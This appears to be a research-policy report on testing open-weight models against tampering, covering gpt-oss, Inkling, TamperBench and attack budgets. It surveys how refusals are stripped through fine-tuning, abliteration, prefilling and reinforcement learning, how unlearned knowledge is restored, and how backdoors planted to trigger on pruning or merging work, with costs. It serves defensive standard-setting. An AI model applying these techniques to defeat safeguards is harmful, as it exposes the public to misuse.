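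OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all its reviewers and acted on 11. METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of those, while METR counts 8, including five of the six urgent ones. One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA gave a safety signal that nothing else provided.

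#### The missing threshold

OpenAI only partly met METR's urgent request for clear criteria for "High". METR wanted to know which expert baselines a model would have to beat, and why. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, considering test results along with threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits recorded in advance. It didn't tell METR what the limits were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

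OpenAI gives two expert baselines for its tacit knowledge test in biology: 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of individual scientists, and 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers combined. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the first but not the second. It beat the experts on Gryphon Free Response and fell short of them on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On a separate virology test, all the models beat the human average. If a model has to pass all five tests to count as High, gpt-oss clearly did not qualify. If three are enough, it qualified under the 63% baseline but not the 80% one.

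Developers do need some room for judgment, because a fixed rule can become obsolete when a better test appears, as happened with TroubleshootingBench midway through this study. METR accepts this and suggests that a developer could update its thresholds regularly if it shares them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. This small step would remove the main doubt about the gpt-oss decision, which is whether OpenAI would have set the same threshold if the model had scored 10 points higher.

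METR also reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI did ask METR to remove a passage on the point where the two disagreed. The passage described how the published study's treatment of the thresholds differed from an earlier draft, and OpenAI wanted it removed because it regards drafts as confidential.

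### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026, and Inkling-Small on July 30. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. OpenAI had considered gpt-oss less useful in the laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual, because it handles only text. That reassurance doesn't apply to Inkling, which also accepts images and sound.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on both models. They covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts that combined text, images and audio in 17 languages. The company reports that the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

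Four outside organizations also had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested for harm to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. Only FAR.AI's topics overlap much with those in the gpt-oss study. The other three organizations examined important risks, but their work can't replace testing an attack on the weights.

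The third part was the fine-tuning study mentioned earlier, in which modified versions of Inkling were comparable to existing open models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls these versions "refusal-suppressed variants" and says they were meant to estimate the model's ability without safeguards. OpenAI also removed refusals as the first part of its testing. If Thinking Machines Lab stopped there, it may have missed any ability an attacker could add through specialist training. For gpt-oss, browsing and biology training added 9 points on each of two tests after the refusals had been removed.

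Neither model card gives scores for the modified versions. Thinking Machines Lab published safety scores only for the model as released. That model scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, where a high score here evidently means safe behavior, and 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, another test of responses to harmful requests. Both scores measure refusals, which the company doesn't treat as a durable safeguard.

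Thinking Machines justified releasing the models mainly on the grounds that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It argued that neither model was among the most capable at the frontier. Inkling's general scores give some support to this premise. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for coding agents, it scored 63.8%, compared with 82.7% for the open model GLM 5.2. But a general coding score is only indirect evidence about danger, and the modified versions' scores on dangerous tasks would have been much more useful.

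Inkling-Small makes the marginal case harder to judge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that it outscores the larger Inkling on some tests, including GPQA (89.5% vs. 87.2%) and the programming test SWE-bench Verified (80.2% vs. 77.6%). A compressed version of Inkling-Small also runs on a single high-end chip, while the compressed Inkling needs at least four, so an attacker with a small budget might prefer the smaller model. Thinking Machines tested refusal-suppressed versions of both models, but without the scores, outsiders can't tell how close the smaller one came to the best open model that runs on similar hardware.

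### What the developers disclosed

The table compares what the developers published about fine-tuning attacks on their own models.

| Model | Attack before release | Scores for the attacked model | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | Refusals removed; further training in biology and cybersecurity | Yes, for both fields | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio also ran tests |
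| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, August 2025) | None reported; OpenAI attacked only the larger model | No | None specific to this model's fine-tuning |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Refusals suppressed; tested for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | No | Four testers with early access to the model |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Same as Inkling | No | External evaluations reported |
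| Muse Glimmer (Meta), Gemma 4 (Google), Mistral Large 4 (Mistral), Nemotron (NVIDIA), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), any newer OpenAI open model | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" leaves open whether these developers published such tests.

Because of the difference in the third column, a reader who thinks OpenAI chose the wrong expert baseline can apply another one to the published scores and see whether the conclusion holds, but can only accept or reject the overall judgment of Inkling's developer. A later developer who wants to use Inkling as the baseline for its own marginal comparison would first have to run its own fine-tuning attack on Inkling.

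A detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, so developers have a safety reason to disclose little. Wallace and colleagues therefore described their training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. They judged that the value of openness at this level of detail outweighed the risk. Publishing test names and scores reveals even less about how to carry out an attack, so a release standard could reasonably require at least that much.

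## Which kinds of attack must be covered?

OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and specialist biology data. Thinking Machines, as far as its model cards show, only suppressed Inkling's refusals. Both companies tested a modified model before release, so both would meet a standard that required only that. A useful standard has to specify which kinds of attack testers must run.

### What an attack can achieve

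A change to a model can remove its refusals, so that it gives help it was already able to give. It can restore suppressed knowledge, which the developer trained the model not to show but which is still in the weights. Or it can add a new capability, meaning knowledge or skill the weights didn't contain before.

Developers usually suppress a model's knowledge through unlearning, which is training meant to make a finished model perform as if it had never learned a subject. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to restore it with five kinds of prompting attack and six kinds of tampering.

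The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. One unlearning method lowered this to 24%, about what guessing would give. The best prompting attack raised it to only 38%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. For another method, the score was 26% after unlearning, 28% after the best prompting attack and 66% after the best tampering attack. A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning attacks were very short, probably too short to teach the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

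Only one method, TAR, resisted the attacks, with a worst score of 36%. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. But TAR models often couldn't write fluent text, so their resistance was of little use.

### The classes of attack

The table sorts the main attacks by what the attacker changes and what the attacker needs.

| Attack | What changes | What it needs | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
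| Full fine-tuning on harmful data | All the weights | Harmful examples and a lot of memory | Removes refusals; restores suppressed knowledge; can add capability if the data contain it |
| LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data | A small set of added weights | Harmful examples and less memory | Same as full fine-tuning, though large additions are less certain |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Weights, often through LoRA | Harmful examples combined with a jailbreak prompt | Removes refusals |
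| Multilingual fine-tuning | Weights | Harmful examples in another language | Removes refusals, including in other languages |
| Benign fine-tuning | Weights | Ordinary text | Weakens refusals; can restore some suppressed knowledge |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Tasks and a way to score the answers | Removes refusals; can add skills |
| Continued pretraining | All the weights | A large collection of specialist text and the most computing | Adds knowledge, including what the developer filtered out |
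| Abliteration | Weights, by direct editing | Sample prompts but no training | Removes refusals |
| Pruning | Deletes some of the weights | Ordinary compression software | Can restore some suppressed knowledge |
| Merging | Blends the weights of two or more models | A second, compatible model | Combines missing refusals with another model's abilities |
| Activation attacks | The model's internal activity while it runs | Control over the running model | Removes refusals; can restore suppressed knowledge |

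The effect of a fine-tuning attack depends heavily on the data. Fine-tuning on a few dozen compliant answers mostly teaches the model to stop refusing. When the data is a large collection of specialist text, the same procedure starts to resemble continued pretraining and can add knowledge the model lacked.

Reinforcement learning should be covered separately because the attacker doesn't have to write any harmful answers. The model produces them, and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Token Buncher*, a 2025 paper, reports that models trained this way were more likely to answer harmful queries than models given ordinary harmful fine-tuning. *Bait* (2026) describes several other studies that reached the same conclusion, and notes that the method can break a model's safeguards while preserving its abilities. Both papers propose defenses against harmful reinforcement learning, which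 gives the researchers some reason to stress the danger. But OpenAI saw a similar effect with gpt-oss, whose refusals nearly disappeared while its science score held steady.

Pruning and benign fine-tuning are weaker attacks. In experiments by Che and colleagues, they gave results similar to prompting attacks that don't use the model's internals. Both still belong in the table because ordinary users often prune and fine-tune models without meaning any harm.

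Compression can also trigger behavior that a malicious publisher has planted. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes a model that looks harmless when downloaded but misbehaves once the user prunes it. The publisher doesn't need to know which pruning method the user will choose. *All-in-One* (2026) extends this to merging and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The planted behavior also appeared after five of six other conversions that the researchers hadn't trained for. A dishonest developer's own tests can't protect users, but an outside tester could run the common conversions with little effort and repeat the safety tests on the results.

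### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models in TamperBench, all from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave eight of the nine attacks the full search of 40 trials per model, or 320 trials in total for each model, under the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. They ran the remaining attack, which alters the model's internal representation of a prompt, in a single configuration because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

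Each of the 21 models had a harm score above 0.74 after at least one attack. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a prompt includes an apparently good reason to, produced the highest score on 14 of them and averaged 0.84. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Two other forms of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.79 and 0.76, and fine-tuning on harmful examples in French also averaged 0.76.

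These averages are close together. A tester who had run only LoRA would have learned that the refusals can be removed, but not exactly to what extent. On seven models, a different attack from competing-objectives tuning worked best, which is a reason to run several. The set of nine attacks is still narrow, because eight are forms of fine-tuning and none is abliteration, reinforcement learning, continued pretraining, pruning or merging.

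The activation attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened the safeguards, though less than malicious training did. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harm score averaged 0.35 after the two benign attacks and 0.85 after the malicious ones.

The results also differed between versions of the same model. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with chat and safety training were generally a little less harmful after an attack than the base versions without it. At 4 billion parameters, harmfulness across malicious attacks averaged 0.76 for the trained version and 0.84 for the base version. In the Llama family, the trained versions were more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they followed instructions better and so gave more useful answers once they complied. A developer that plans to publish both versions should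 therefore test both against these attacks.

A lower score doesn't always mean a stronger safeguard. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 under malicious attack, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

#### Larger models

Hossain and colleagues also ran 30-trial searches on two larger models. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. Competing-objectives tuning took Qwen3-32B to 0.88, about the same as the smaller model's 0.89. These searches covered only one attack on Llama and two on Qwen, with fewer trials than the main study, so they are weak evidence about which attack is worst at that size.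 But they make it unlikely that size alone protects a model.

#### A defense that worked only against a weak attack

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack. Four gave little or no protection against the worst attack. The TAR version lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before it was attacked it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

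In a second experiment, the researchers themselves applied seven defenses to each of three models. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70.

The researchers then weakened the LoRA attack by shortening the training and mixing in only a little harmful data, and tuned two of the defenses to resist this version. On Qwen3-8B, one tuned defense, Booster, which tries to reduce how much a step of harmful training can achieve, lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82. Both attacks were LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, so either would satisfy a rule that named only the class of attack, and the standard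 needs a separate rule for the attack's size.

### Attacks that need no training

TamperBench left open how well defenses against fine-tuning work against an attacker who doesn't fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, using abliteration and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This doesn't directly change the weights or activations, so it isn't strictly tampering, but anyone who runs the model can do it.

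They tested two safeguards, TAR and SEAM. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins its general ability. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests, as the percentage of requests that led to an answer an automatic judge considered harmful.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
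| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, as expected, since SEAM is designed to penalize an attacker for training the model and abliteration involves no training. The model also kept nearly all of its general ability, with its score on the exam-style test MMLU falling from 63.0% to 61.5%.

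TAR did better, but the results are less certain. The paper gives TAR's HarmBench figure after abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another. In a later comparison with a different judge, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests rather than 26%. TAR also scored only about 47% on MMLU before the attack, compared with 68% for the unprotected model.

The figures in the table favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of abliteration and counted a request as answered if any worked. When they used separate requests to choose a single variant in advance, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten variants, the HarmBench rate rose to 93%. An attacker may therefore need to try more than one variant, but far fewer than 96.

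The attacks also worked across model families. Among models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, abliteration raised the success rate against TAR from 5% to 76% on a Gemma model and from 1% to 26% on a Qwen model.

#### The proposed remedy

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which simulates abliteration during safety training and trains the model to stay safe afterwards. On a small Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% with no other safeguard, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. ART alone also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, compared with none before.

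On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but had no effect on harmful fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. With ART and TAR combined, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. That is a real improvement, but a release decision can't depend on a safeguard that fails on two-thirds of requests after abliteration. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will probably require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

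### Modified models in circulation

A tester with little money might ask which attacks people use in practice. Abliteration is now probably the most common. NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A research consortium in Omaha that studies terrorism says abliterated models outnumber the models on the site that people have modified in other ways.

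Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models for July under several labels for models without safeguards, and the CBS News count was higher. These counts used different search terms at different times and may include copies of the same model, so they can't show how fast the number of these models is growing.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models between January 2024 and early March 2026. Most of the copies were in formats that run on ordinary computers. After somebody released a program that automates abliteration in late 2025, the number of originals published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. A language model sorted the models and nobody checked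 its work by hand, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but an error would have to be very large to hide a change of this size.

The copies make a modified model hard to withdraw. Three accounts produced 52% of them. Hugging Face no longer hosts the models from one of those accounts, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist.

Removing a model's safeguards has become easy. Financial Times reporters removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer of the program they used claims that people have made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded those models 13 million times. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a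 web browser, so users don't need a computer that can run them.

An attack method's popularity is an imperfect guide to its danger. Many people who use these models want fiction, pornography or help with legitimate security work, and a well-funded attacker may choose a method that hobbyists never use. The models in circulation are also mostly small. About 41% of the entries 10a Labs found had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't produce a usable abliterated version of the largest Llama model they tested.

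Every suite should still include the cheapest and most common attacks. People will almost certainly try them, often within hours of release, and they cost a developer very little to run. Testing them also shows how modified models that will soon exist are likely to behave, whereas the models produced by more elaborate attacks may never exist outside the test. If a developer claims that its safeguards are durable without testing abliteration, a reader with a laptop may be able to disprove the claim in an afternoon.

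### What refusal tests miss

A successful attack on a model's refusals shows testers what the model will do with the knowledge it already has. A capable attacker may also add knowledge, as OpenAI's browsing and biology training did for gpt-oss, and the higher test scores could matter for a model close to the threshold.

The omission is worse for a model protected mainly by filtering its training data, because an attacker can supply the missing material through further training or, as O'Brien and colleagues found, just by putting it in the prompt. A release decision that relies on the model lacking this material needs tests that train the model on expert data and tests that use retrieval tools, which find relevant documents and give them to the model.

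Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only defenses based on refusal. Their harm test is also poorly suited to finding new capability. For that, a tester needs questions with known correct answers, or tasks like the protocol debugging that OpenAI used.

Combined attacks are another gap. In an example from Kuo and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM gave harmful answers to 3% of BeaverTails requests without an attack, 20% with prefilling, and 41% with abliteration. Using both attacks together raised the rate to 80%, compared with the 58% expected if their effects had simply added up.

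Combining attacks doesn't always help the attacker. When TAR replaced SEAM on the same model, abliteration alone succeeded 22% of the time and the combination only 13%. Nobody could have predicted this result or the SEAM one from the separate scores, which is a reason to test attacks both separately and together.

Attackers combine methods outside the laboratory too. 10a Labs found 547 merged models and notes that people use merging to improve abilities such as reasoning in models without safeguards. Someone could also start from an abliterated copy, train it on specialist data and attach a search tool. Each step may be unremarkable, and a different person can carry out each one.

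### A coverage rule

Coverage should depend on what the release decision relies on. A standard could adopt this rule:

1. Every suite includes abliteration, LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data, jailbreak-tuning and benign fine-tuning. These are cheap or common, or have given the worst results in published tests.
2. For each protection that the developer relies on, the suite includes attacks that could defeat it. Unlearning calls for fine-tuning on related text. Filtered data calls for continued pretraining on expert material and for tests with retrieval.
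3. If the developer claims that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the suite includes reinforcement learning on the relevant tasks, with the tools an attacker would have.
4. The tester combines the most effective way of removing refusals with the most effective way of adding capability, and also reports each result separately.
5. The worst result counts. The developer publishes a reason for every class of attack it leaves out.

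Under this rule, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss would nearly pass on coverage, but OpenAI would still need to add abliteration and further training on the missing documents. Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling would fall well short, unless the company did more than its model cards describe.

Che and colleagues offer some support for testing several classes of attack. When they used the results of a few attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting, the most predictive sets usually mixed attacks from several families. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also affected the same models differently, so a tester shouldn't treat one as a substitute for the other.

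The rule's weakness is that it can list only known attacks, and a developer can train against the list. ART shows how this might happen. It cut the success of abliteration by a third but did not reduce the success of fine-tuning attacks, so it would have looked like major progress under a standard that named only abliteration. A longer list makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because each class of attack contains many variants and a developer may test with a mild one.

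A tester also cannot run every combination of attacks. The 11 classes in the table make 55 pairs, and 40 trials for each pair would total 2,200 per model, nearly seven times as many as in TamperBench's search. That total excludes combinations of three attacks and differences in the order in which an attacker applies them. The fourth requirement covers the pair that seems most dangerous before testing, but the SEAM and TAR results suggest that such guesses can be wrong.

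## How large an attack must be tested?

A standard that names only the kinds of attack doesn't specify how hard a tester must try. A developer who ran only TamperBench's weakened LoRA attack could honestly have reported a pass for a defense that failed against the full-strength version.

Papers on safeguards often give the size of an attack as a single number, such as "the model resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning". That number leaves out most of the resources the attacker used.

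### The parts of a budget

A step is one update of the model's weights. Before each update, the model works through a batch of training examples. Each example contains some number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The total amount of training text is:

tokens = steps × batch size × tokens per example

Two attackers can both train for 1,000 steps and use very different amounts of text. An attacker who trains on one example of 512 tokens per batch uses about half a million tokens, while one who trains on 128 examples of 2,048 tokens per batch uses 262 million, or 512 times as many.

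A token count isn't enough to describe the size of an attack either, because it leaves out the learning rate and the batch size. The same count can also come from a few examples repeated many times, which is a poor way to teach a model a new subject.

The content of the training data can matter more than the amount. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most refusals with only 51 harmful examples, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of training on biology papers. Tse and colleagues point out that a safety-trained model will write harmful examples if prompted in the right way, so an attacker may not have to collect them. Expert material is harder to get, though Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

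Searching over settings also adds to the cost of testing. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) describes an earlier study by Qi, Wei and colleagues of two safeguards, TAR and RepNoise. In that study, changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests. A tester has to do this search, but an attacker can copy settings that worked for somebody else.

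Attackers can also trade hardware, expertise and time for one another. LoRA reduces the memory an attacker needs. Someone who doesn't understand abliteration can run a program that automates it, and someone in a hurry can rent eight machines for a day instead of one for eight days. If a standard limits only one of these resources, an attacker who is short of it can often use more of another.

### Budgets in published studies

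O'Brien and colleagues compared their own fine-tuning attacks with those in ten earlier studies that tried to bring out hazardous biology knowledge in models of at least 1 billion parameters. The earlier studies came from Deeb and Roger and from groups led by Fan, Hu (not the Hu of the LoRA paper), Sheshadri, Che, Łucki, Qian, Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi. For each study, the table gives the largest reported value of each quantity. The last column gives the number of examples processed, counting repeats, calculated as steps times batch size.

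| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu (2024) | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri (2024) | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan (2025) | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che (2025) | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki (2024) | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian (2025) | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger (2024) | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Muhamed (2025) | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
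| Tamirisa | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi (2024) | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Łucki's group ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa's but processed less than a twentieth as many examples, so a ranking by steps would put these two attacks in the wrong order for most purposes. Multiplying a study's largest batch by its longest run gives an upper limit on the examples processed, since the two may come from different experiments. The totals also reflect the attacks researchers ran, some of which were much longer than necessary. Wallace and colleagues' attack on gpt-oss is missing because they didn't publish its number of examples or steps, although it was probably among the largest.

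According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defenses often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the best resistance that Casper and colleagues know of is around several hundred fine-tuning steps.

The two figures are in different units, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. At a batch size of 64, 300 steps process 19,200 examples, so "several hundred steps" and "tens of thousands of examples" could describe the same attack. At a batch size of 1, 300 steps would process only 300 examples. Better evidence that inventors overestimate their defenses comes from repeat tests like the one by Qi's group, in which outsiders attacked the same safeguards and reached different conclusions.

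### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues asked whether defenses survive if the attacker simply trains for longer. They began with a survey of fifteen defenses. Some of these try to stop a model from learning harmful behavior, and others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. In every case, the defense assumes a limited attacker. One group of defenses, for example, trains the weights θ to keep this quantity low:

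max over δ in Δ of L(θ + δ)

L is a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones properly. Δ is a set of small changes to the weights or to the model's internal activity. The training protects the model against changes within Δ, but an attacker who keeps fine-tuning will eventually make changes outside it. Other defenses prepare the model for a short simulated attack, sometimes of a single step, but after release a real attacker can run a longer one.

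The researchers tested six of the fifteen defenses. Vaccine, VAA and a method based on unlearning use the formula above or something close to it. Booster and CTRAP each simulate one harmful training step. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this training will damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

They applied each defense to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers. Each run lasted three epochs (passes through the data), or 3,375 steps of eight examples each. They repeated every run at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the same models without a defense.

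At 21 points in each run, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests that weren't in the training data, and an automatic grader gave the answers StrongREJECT scores. The model also answered 600 questions from four tests of general ability.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. The defenses made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate. After three epochs, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

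Some attacks made the model more capable as well as more harmful. With Vaccine on Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

#### Exceptions and damaged models

VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception, with a harm score that stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. However, few developers would want to publish the defended model, because it scored only 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. The defense had already removed more than a third of the measured ability, and the attack at the highest learning rate lowered the score further, to 0.378.

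In other runs the attack raised harmfulness but damaged the model. With CTRAP on Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about 13%. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, and general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to guessing. If a standard applied TamperBench's 10% limit on ability loss to these scores, neither attack would count as successful based on its final model. A model saved earlier in the CTRAP run might still count, which is a reason to measure during training as well as at the end.

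All 72 runs showed an increase, but each used only one random seed, so the smallest increases may be noise. Several runs also produced models that an attacker wouldn't want. The researchers used the same 600 questions to choose settings for four of the defenses, so those questions aren't an independent check on ability. But the average increase is much too large for chance to explain.

In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. In these runs, the defense delayed the attack very little, if at all.

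### Cost curves

A cost curve plots a model's harmfulness and general ability against the attacker's effort. Zloczower and colleagues measured effort as the number of tokens in the harmful answers the model had trained on. They plotted it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width, and drew the undefended model's curve on the same plot.

The horizontal distance between the two curves shows how much more training the attacker needs to reach the same harm score. Suppose an undefended model reaches a score of 0.5 after 1 million tokens and the defended one reaches it after 8 million. The defense has made the attack eight times as long, which is a real improvement, but if the original attack cost $2, the new one still costs only $16. The vertical distance shows how much less harmful the defended model is after the same amount of training.

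A curve can also reveal whether the tester stopped too early. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, recommends plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations and checking that twice as many iterations wouldn't succeed more often. If H(B) is the highest harm score the tester finds with budget B, and ε is the measurement error, the check is:

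H(2B) − H(B) ≤ ε

If the difference is larger than ε, the attack was still improving, so the tester should double the budget again. According to the guide, there are few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. This suggests testing at ten times the budget as well as double, at least when the attack takes little compute.

A model that meets this condition may still be unsafe, since its harm score may have stopped rising at 0.9. The check only shows that more of the same attack is unlikely to make the model worse, and even that conclusion can be wrong for two reasons. First, some defenses may keep the score nearly flat early in training and then fail, making it rise steeply. A tester who doubles the budget within the flat stretch will see no change. Second, the score can flatten because the tester's own settings slow training. Zloczower and colleagues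 used a common schedule that raises the learning rate at the start and then gradually lowers it, so the last steps hardly change the weights. To check the effect of doubling, a tester should start a new run with a schedule twice as long, rather than just compare the middle and end of an existing run.

For the same reason, the early part of a curve overestimates the minimum effort an attacker needs. An attacker planning a short run would set the learning rate to suit it.

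The check applies to the other parts of the budget too. More steps on the same 9,000 examples may not strengthen the attack, even if adding another 9,000 examples would. A tester who has tried 20 settings can try 20 more and see whether the worst score changes.

### What the computing costs

A simple formula gives the approximate computing needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

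For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. LoRA skips some of this work because most of the weights stay frozen, so its total is closer to four than six.

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens:

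6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI developers commonly rent, can sustain around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At that speed, the attack takes about 31,000 seconds, or a little under nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues measured a higher speed, 5.58 × 10¹⁴, when they trained their models from scratch.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At these prices, the attack would cost between $24 and $30.

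The real cost may be somewhat higher than the formula gives. O'Brien and colleagues ran four versions of their attack and report a time of about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. If that time covered all four versions, the formula is nearly exact. If each version took that long, the formula is too low by a factor of about four, and one attack would cost roughly $90 to $120 at H100 prices. Casper and colleagues' estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars is about right in either case.

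The attacks by Zloczower and colleagues were even cheaper. They used at most 512 tokens per example, so a full three-epoch run covered no more than 14 million tokens. For a model of 8 billion parameters, the formula gives less than half an hour on one H100. Undoing a defense would therefore cost under $2, excluding the cost of choosing settings and testing the results.

OpenAI assumed that an attacker on gpt-oss would have a seven-figure budget. At the two EconoTimes prices, $1 million would pay for about 33,000 to 42,000 repetitions of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Resistance to 10,000 steps is the best result in the table of published budgets, but such an attacker could exceed that effort many thousands of times.

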